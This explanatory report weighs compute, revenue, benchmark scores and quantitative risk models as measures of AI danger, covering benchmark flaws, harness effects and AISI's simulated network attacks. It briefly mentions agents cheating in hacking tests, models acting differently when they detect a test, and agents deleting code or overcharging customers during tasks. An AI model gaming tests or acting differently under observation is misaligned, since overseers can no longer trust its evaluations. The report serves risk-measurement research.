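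Training compute also excludes inference compute, which a model uses when it answers questions. A user can get better answers from the same reasoning model by giving it more time. Tools have a similar effect. Claude Code connects Anthropic's models to files and other software, which makes them much more useful to programmers without further training. Someone planning a cyberattack could benefit in the same way.

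GPT-5 is the clearest recent evidence against ranking models by compute. OpenAI probably trained it on less total compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training, on a smaller model. A regulator comparing the two by compute would have scrutinized GPT-4.5 more closely, even though it was the weaker model.

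Erben and colleagues had written that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers stopped enlarging their base models and relied on low-compute improvements in later training. They saw no sign of this shift in the growth of training compute up to 2024. GPT-5 looks like a partial case of it, though perhaps a temporary one. Epoch argued that OpenAI would probably return to larger training runs for GPT-6, and once reasoning training also takes a lot of compute, the most capable models may again be those trained with the most compute in total.

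In 2024, before reasoning models appeared, the AI researcher Sara Hooker made a broader criticism. She argued that the relation between compute and capability was becoming unpredictable, that smaller models often outperformed larger ones, and that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold had a clear scientific basis. Much of what has happened since supports her first two points. On the third, Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should better explain their choice of threshold.

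### Does compute work as a first filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, accept that compute is a crude measure and want to use it only as a first filter before closer tests. False alarms matter little at that stage, but missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, and distillation and low-compute reasoning training both make it more likely.

Erben and colleagues reply that the largest training runs still tend to produce the most advanced capabilities, so the filter catches new dangers when they first appear, and that the Commission can designate smaller models individually. The first point is fairly convincing, even allowing for GPT-5. The second is weaker, because the Commission has no grounds to designate a small model until someone has evaluated what it can do, and the filter was meant to decide which models to evaluate.

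The AI Act's threshold can also change. The Commission must amend it when technical progress makes this necessary, and can do so without reopening the whole law. But the process has been slow. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

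By April 2026 the 10^25 FLOP figure was about two and a half years old. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 took about 6 × 10^23 by April 2026. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, the same capability took about 10^22 FLOP, which is below the level at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

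It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. Erben and colleagues also recommend raising it, to 10^26, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 during 2025 and 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. However, the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

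A compute threshold should rise with the frontier if the regulator is worried that new models will have unexpected abilities. But if the worry is that a particular ability will spread, a rising threshold stops covering models with that ability just as more people can afford them. Erben and colleagues suggest that society may have learned to cope with last year's models by then. That seems plausible for online fraud, but it would be much harder to adapt within a year or two to models that help people make biological weapons.

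Epoch AI doubts that updating the compute threshold will be enough. Occasional updates could account for more efficient pre-training, but developers also keep adding new kinds of training, and nobody knows how much capability each kind adds or how they interact. An updated threshold would still count all FLOP equally, whatever kind of training they were used for.

### Early notice and limited public data

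Training compute has the longest lead time of the three main indicators, but it doesn't reflect what happens after training. The total stays the same when a company removes a safeguard, gives the model access to the internet or gains another hundred million users, or when somebody steals the model. Further training does add to the total, but companies that update their models continuously may have no obvious moment at which to report a new figure.

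The public often does not know a model's total training compute. Companies must sometimes report it to the EU authorities, but Erben and colleagues say that companies rarely publish it. They found that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only developer of reasoning models that had released detailed information. Epoch is confident that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5 but calls the exact numbers uncertain. The leading closed models of 2026 have no confirmed public totals, so outsiders must estimate them from what they can learn about a company's chips, spending and results.

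Analysts can use scaling laws in reverse to estimate a model's training compute from its performance. This may help a regulator spot an undeclared training run, but as a measure of risk it adds nothing to the test scores, because the estimate is derived from those scores.

### Revenue as an alternative

California and New York add a second measure, the developer's annual revenue. Accountants already audit revenue, and it does not depend on how a company divides its compute between pre-training, distillation and experiments. Using revenue also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that governments could regulate organisations as well as individual models, since one company may produce dozens of related models that are hard to tell apart.

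Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger than compute. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product on sale could train a very capable model and have almost no revenue. A large retailer could pass $500 million in revenue in a few days without training anything, which is why both states combine revenue with a compute threshold. SB 53 also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can release a frontier model before the stricter duties apply to it.

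## What do evaluation scores reveal about danger?

Training compute and revenue describe a developer's resources, whereas evaluation scores come from testing the model. Testing brings new sources of error, because somebody has to choose the tasks, tools and rules for marking answers.

### Building and running an evaluation

Many evaluations now test agents, which are AI systems that can plan and act with little human input. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the parts of such a test. The benchmark supplies the tasks and solutions. The scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model, and the harness is the infrastructure that runs the test and grades the result. Many people use "harness" for both the scaffold and this infrastructure.

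FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is an example of how an evaluation works. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives a question and can reason about it, run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, and submit a short program that returns its answer. It may use up to a million tokens, but if it reaches 660,000 without answering, the harness makes it submit an answer. The model earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one.

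METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Staff check the results for cheating and for runs that used up their tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more.

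The number of attempts matters because different people need different things from a model. Suppose it succeeds at a task 30% of the time and each attempt is independent:

chance of at least one success in five attempts = 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

chance of five successes in five attempts = 0.3^5 ≈ 0.2%

The chance that a model succeeds at least once in many attempts matters to a hacker who can keep trying, while a bank that wants to automate its payments needs to know how likely the model is to succeed every time. Real attempts at the same task are not fully independent. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so extra attempts could help only with the rest.

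### Why a low score proves little

An evaluation score is usually a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model may fail a task that it could complete with more time or a suitable tool. Completing a task does show that the model can do it, as long as it did not cheat.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, tested how much these limits affect scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports runs of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. When a model's working memory filled up, it wrote a summary and carried on, and it could submit up to 999 answers. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tests, scores kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a test with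 a small fixed budget may understate the abilities of each generation by more than the last. The methods were deliberately simple, and McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Faults in the test can also lower a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases where tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks, and a scoring bug that understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Some harnesses also count refusals as failures, so a model that refuses to write an attack program scores the same as one that doesn't know how, even though someone may later find a way around the refusal.

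The lower bound fails when a model gets the right answer without the skill. Agents in hacking tests have found the solutions in online blogs, for example. (Some models also act differently when they detect a test.)

### Three kinds of test

| Kind of test | Example | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | FrontierMath | The model is more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous |
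| Dangerous-capability test | AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks | The model could do serious damage in the wrong hands |
| Test of safe behaviour | HarmBench, a set of harmful requests | The model usually refuses to help |

A high score is a sign of more danger on a dangerous-capability test and less danger on a test of safe behaviour. A model that can break into a network but refuses to do so for most users can score high on both.

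Companies also use general benchmarks in decisions about danger. OpenAI tracks how well its models do software engineering as part of the Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. A fault in a general coding benchmark can therefore affect a safety decision.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University, gives each model an average score that people commonly read as a measure of its safety. Four of the five datasets in HELM Safety could plausibly measure the same thing, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether they do in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. On three of the four, the average pass rate across models was between 92% and 94%, so the scores hardly differentiated the models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, was still useful for comparing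 them.

They then applied a method that psychologists use to check exams. In its basic form, it assumes that one underlying ability explains which questions each candidate passes:

chance of passing = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Stewart and colleagues fitted versions of this model to most of the answers that 81 AI models gave to 398 HarmBench items, then used them to predict the rest. The best version with a single ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258.

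The 100 copyright items in HarmBench are the oddest part of the mixture. Whether a model recites a song lyric depends mostly on whether it memorised the lyric in training, which has little to do with its willingness to help a poisoner. A model that passed 90% of the other 298 items but failed every copyright item would score 67%, the same as a far more dangerous model that passed every copyright item but only 56% of the others.

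Removing the copyright items did not fully solve the problem, because two abilities still predicted the remaining answers slightly better than one. The audit is limited because two language models judged the answers, many of the 81 models tested are closely related, and the analysis covers only one release of one benchmark. But it still shows that these models' HarmBench scores do not measure a single tendency to refuse.

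Other benchmarks have a clearer subject but flawed questions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of the bug and edits the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used a different name failed.

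About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were flawed. A model that solved everything else would score 84%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%. However, models passed some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions from training. Some errors in the benchmark therefore lowered scores, while others raised them.

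OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The lower of the audit's two counts, from an automated review, was 27.4%. By that count, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored 72.6%, but the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. At least 7.7 points of that score must therefore have come from broken tasks. Models could pass some broken tasks because the tests accepted incomplete repairs.

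FrontierMath had errors as well, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Most of the problems are private, so outsiders had little chance of finding the errors. It is encouraging that Epoch looked for them and published the result, but developers had been reporting scores on the faulty version for months.

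### One model, two scores

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, depending on the harness used. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with a typical human. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for both harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

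| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with no extra reasoning.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 7.8% with it, so the like-for-like improvement was about eightfold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. The basic interface had also lowered Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public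 set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings.

The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because a criminal will use the best harness they can get. The features in OpenAI's adapter are available to any developer who pays for access. Better harnesses may also appear after a model's release. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If a new harness produced a similar gain on a hacking test, the danger would rise even though the model, its training compute and its official score stayed the same.

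### From the test to real use

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They find that tests often seem to overstate usefulness because real tasks are more complicated. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench.

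METR's tasks are also self-contained and have a clear definition of success, whereas employees usually have to deal with other people and vague instructions. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

An evaluation can overstate a model's usefulness to an employer and to a criminal by different amounts, so it would be a mistake to apply the same correction to both. Somebody who writes malicious software may not need code that colleagues can maintain. But an attacker does have to get past a target's defences, which many tests leave out.

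### Running out of hard tasks

Most evaluation scores are the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes, so they cannot exceed 100%. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. The FrontierMath tier has 43 problems, so a model at 98% has about one left to solve. A later model that was ten times as capable could gain only two more points. This is called saturation, and once a test of dangerous skills reaches it, the scores cannot show any further growth in danger.

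METR's time horizon is an attempt at a scale without a fixed top. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

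Time horizons are measured in hours, a meaningful unit, but these hours do not add up as tonnes of carbon dioxide do. METR notes that solving a thousand one-hour problems is not a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. Hours also mean different things in different fields. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

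The scale still depends on having tasks that are long enough. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours, according to METR's later analysis of the method (2026). If a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to half. The margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction, so a measured horizon of eight hours could be anywhere from four to sixteen. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves to the data would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

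In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would fix this for a while, but they require a lot of expert time. A single expert would need two and a half working weeks to attempt a 100-hour task once, and METR would need many such tasks and several experts.

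### A simulated attack on a company

AISI's test The Last Ones comes much closer to a specific danger. It simulates a company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The evaluators give the model access to the network, tell it to attack and allow it up to 100 million tokens. They count the steps the model completes as well as full attacks.

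In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of a simulation, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was still making progress when it reached the token limit. It failed at Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves an industrial control system, although it got stuck in the office network and never properly reached the industrial part.

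The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did about as well as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, at around 22 steps. It also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI had tested by May, solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and became the first model to complete both simulations. Epoch AI describes this version as much stronger than the early one and attributes some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview's abilities to people testing different versions. AISI's April result was out of date within weeks, so a score needs to be reported with the exact model version.

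The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. Nobody defends them, they lack some common security tools, and a model incurs no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI expects undefended simulations to become too easy to show differences between the best models, and plans to add monitoring and active responses.

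Even with these gaps, the test is better evidence about cyberattacks than a mathematics score or a FLOP count. Each step is something a real attacker might do, so the test meets Hopkins's condition that what is counted should belong to the same causal sequence as the feared event.

### How much warning?

Evaluations give less notice than training compute because developers must train a model before anyone can test it. Developers can test unfinished versions, but a model may improve a lot after an early test, as Mythos Preview did. Evaluators also cannot keep up with every release. In the summer of 2026, METR's page still listed no time horizon for GPT-5.5 and two other recent models.

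Partial scores can give more warning than pass-or-fail scores. If The Last Ones had counted only complete attacks, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero, and Mythos Preview's success would have looked sudden. Counting completed steps showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack.

Trends in evaluation scores can extend the warning further if they hold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's November 2025 estimate had the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. A task eight times longer than today's models can manage is three doublings away, so the first estimate gives two years of warning and the second about 14 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI does not yet know whether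 they mark a new, faster trend.

### Access, safeguards and intent

Like a training compute total, a model's score on The Last Ones doesn't depend on how many people can use the model or what filters the developer adds, because the test is meant to measure what the model can do when it attempts the task. The score also doesn't reflect how many people want to attack a company or how well their targets are protected.

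A model's safeguards and the public's access to it can change quickly after the evaluation. A developer may open a restricted model to the public. If it publishes the model's weights, it cannot take them back, and Bengio and colleagues note that users can then remove the safeguards more easily.

A pass-or-fail score can also hide harm that the model does by itself. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent scores zero whether it fails because of a small typing error or by deleting a whole branch of the project's code. In one customer-service benchmark, agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount.

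Defenders of evaluations can argue that capability is the best predictor of danger available before release. Nobody can count a model's users or victims at that stage, and its safeguards may change or fail. Capability also limits some dangers, because access and bad intentions will not enable a model to carry out a network attack if it truly lacks the ability. This is why Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds to compute for decisions about release.

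The argument is convincing for high scores. When a model has taken over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, a regulator does not need to know much about the criminals who might misuse it to ask for safeguards. The argument is weaker for low scores, because a bigger budget or a better harness might have raised them. Developers and regulators then have to choose between caution and giving the model the benefit of the doubt. Several companies faced this choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.

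## Can an evaluation score be converted into expected harm?

In climate accounting, the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions (TCRE) converts tonnes of CO2 into degrees of warming. An AI counterpart would convert a model's evaluation score into expected harm, such as money lost or people injured per year. That harm also depends on criminals, victims and defences, so researchers have to estimate the conversion with a risk model.

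### The four factors

The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the organisation's method. For any one kind of attack:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack five companies a year, one attack in ten succeeds, and a success costs the victim $500,000 on average. That makes 1,000 attacks, 100 successes and $50 million of harm a year.

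AI could raise any of the four factors. It might draw in people who previously lacked the skill, let each group attack more companies, help more attacks succeed, or help attackers find more valuable data. If AI raised each factor by half, the harm would grow about fivefold, to roughly $250 million, because the factors multiply (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1).

The method uses the evaluation score as a key risk indicator. Experts first estimate the factors for a world without useful AI, then estimate them again for attackers with a model that reaches a given score. Murray and colleagues hope this will eventually support statements such as "a model that scores above this level will, with 90% confidence, cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year". They don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

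### A trial run on one step

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tested the idea on a single probability in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025). In their scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive emails to employees of a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malicious software and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed in making and installing the software, assuming the emails had worked and the group could use the AI model without restrictions.

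The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers picked five, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and presented them from easiest to hardest. For each puzzle, the experts were told to assume it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it. The starting point, a 25% chance of success without AI, came from professional forecasters in another study.

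Nine experts attended the two-hour online workshop. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers dropped the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question. That left 29 final estimates, and only five people contributed to the figures for each of the three hardest puzzles. The table shows the averages of these estimates, including those for the two groups the workshop split into.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve, by fastest human time | All experts | Group A | Group B |
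|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 36% | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 48% | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 58% | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. If the other factors stayed the same, expected harm would be 1.2 to 1.4 times its original level in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times in the second.

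Most of the uncertainty came from disagreement between the two groups. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied that a puzzle is a neat, isolated problem, whereas real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model. After discussion, the members of each group agreed more closely with one another, but the two groups remained far apart. For the hardest puzzle, both remaining members of Group B answered 38%, while everyone in Group A answered at least 70%.

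The overall average therefore depends partly on who stayed until the end. Three of the last five experts were in Group A. If only two had been, with the same typical answers in each group, the final average would have been about 51% instead of 58%. Some participants also said the rising order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time.

Both groups accepted that the model could solve the puzzle, but they disagreed about what this meant for a real attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement.

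### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to complete attacks. They worked in six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario down into the four factors.
3. Estimate the factors without AI, from past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose benchmarks to serve as risk indicators.
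5. Estimate how the factors change as a model solves harder benchmark tasks.
6. Combine the estimates by computer simulation, keeping track of their uncertainty.

The nine scenarios ranged from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a leading state's top cyber unit stealing weapon designs. The indicators came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

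The probability of success in these models is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps. One scenario is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals steal the victim's files, lock them and demand payment. Without AI, the estimates include a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of then running malicious code and a 70% chance of then gaining an administrator's powers:

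0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%

If AI added ten percentage points to each step, the result would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of success given that the previous step worked.

The fifth step took the most work. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and written reasons. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted covered only this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

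With the best models of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur email fraud. It rose again for a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. So at least part of the fall may come from how the simulated experts answered.

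The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so one that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

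The conversion also loses information before anyone estimates a factor. The best AI system on BountyBench had found five of the flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many flaws, starting with the easiest, they could include before the ranks added up to more than 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the system in the risk model as able to find only the 14 easiest flaws. It had found only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

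Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can already help with comparisons, such as judging which kind of attack deserves attention first.

### Out of date and unchecked

Scores on Cybench have risen quickly. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic tried later that year. Mythos Preview has since completed AISI's simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. All but one of Cybench's 40 tasks took the fastest human teams less than six hours each, so the best current models are probably at or near the top of the scale.

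If so, the pilot's estimate of 40–65% applies today, although its experts were imagining a future model. Further progress would not change the estimate, because the benchmark would be saturated. A regulator who wanted to keep using the conversion would need a harder benchmark and new expert estimates.

Neither SaferAI study compares its estimates of AI's effect with the attacks that followed, and these risk models have not been tested the way climate scientists can test predicted warming against thermometer readings. Such a test would be difficult because victims often keep quiet, attackers rarely reveal their failures, and there is little data on harm that investigators can trace to AI.

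### How errors multiply

In the example of the 200 criminal groups, suppose each of the four factors could be twice or half its estimate. If all four are twice their estimates, the true harm is 2^4 = 16 times the estimated harm, or $800 million instead of $50 million. If all four are half their estimates, the true harm is about $3 million.

This worst case is unlikely if the errors are independent, because an overestimate of one factor will often offset an underestimate of another. If each factor has a one-in-six chance of being more than twice the estimate, all four will be that high only about once in 1,300 cases. Independent errors in a product combine roughly like this:

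combined error = 2^√4 = 4

The number under the root is the number of factors. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a scale where doubling and halving are equally large steps. The product is then as likely to be within a factor of four of its true value as each factor is to be within a factor of two.

| How the errors are related | Range of expected harm | Highest ÷ lowest |
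|---|---|---|
| Independent | $12.5 million to $200 million | 16 |
| Partly linked (a correlation of 0.5) | About $6 million to $450 million | 80 |
| All in the same direction | About $3 million to $800 million | 256 |

For TCRE, the same ratio is only 2.3. Even with independent errors, the harm estimate is much less certain.

The errors are probably correlated, because someone who thinks AI is very useful to criminals, as Group A did, will tend to give high figures for several factors. In its simulations, the December study accounts for this by taking all the factors from one expert at a time. Combining one expert's number of attackers with another's probability of success would let high and low estimates partly cancel out, and the result would look more certain than it is.

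Comparing harm with and without AI can remove some of the error. If there are 400 criminal groups rather than the assumed 200, both harm estimates double and their ratio stays the same. This is a good reason to report AI's effect as a multiple, as the December study does. But the multiple still depends on the experts' guesses about what AI adds, which are the least certain part of the model.

### Weighting failures by real use

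A second route starts from how often people actually ask for something harmful. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They recommend "traceable calibration", which means tying a score to a quantity in the real world, as the freezing point of water anchors a temperature scale. Their version is simple:

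calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government rules and company policies. The shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations between people and chatbots. The table shows the result for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected failures to refuse, per million requests |
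|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

On the benchmark, the model failed about nine times as often with sexual content as with self-harm. After weighting, the ratio is about a thousand to one. These figures hold only if real requests resemble the test questions, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample. The figures also leave out severity, although eleven bad answers about self-harm may do more damage than thousands of explicit stories.

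For copyright, Yu and colleagues carry the calculation through to money. They imagine a service with a thousand daily users, who send 3.65 million requests a year:

0.6% (failure rate) × 1% (share of relevant requests) × 0.2% (chance of legal action) × 3.65 million × $31,591 (typical award) ≈ $14,000 a year

They give this figure as an order of magnitude, about $10,000, and stress that it is only an illustration. The 1% is the share of requests that use a known trick to get round safeguards for any purpose, because no figure exists for copyright alone. Using the typical award also understates the expected cost, because a few awards run into the millions and pull the average up. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as their published spread suggests, the average award is about 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost would be close to $180,000.

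Yu and colleagues' most useful example concerns the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential for harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The inputs are rough, and the result is an estimate of exposure rather than a count of people harmed. But the difference in use is real, and testing the models alone could not reveal it.

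### Testing people with and without AI

The third route is a randomised uplift trial. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI model and compare how many succeed. Experts then don't have to guess how a benchmark score affects a person's chance of success. That guess was the main source of disagreement in SaferAI's pilot.

Hong and colleagues ran such a trial with 153 biology novices, using models from mid-2025. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. They also pooled the results across tasks and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

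The completion rates alone provide very little evidence, because only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, out of about 76 in each. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, so this one could easily have missed a doubling.

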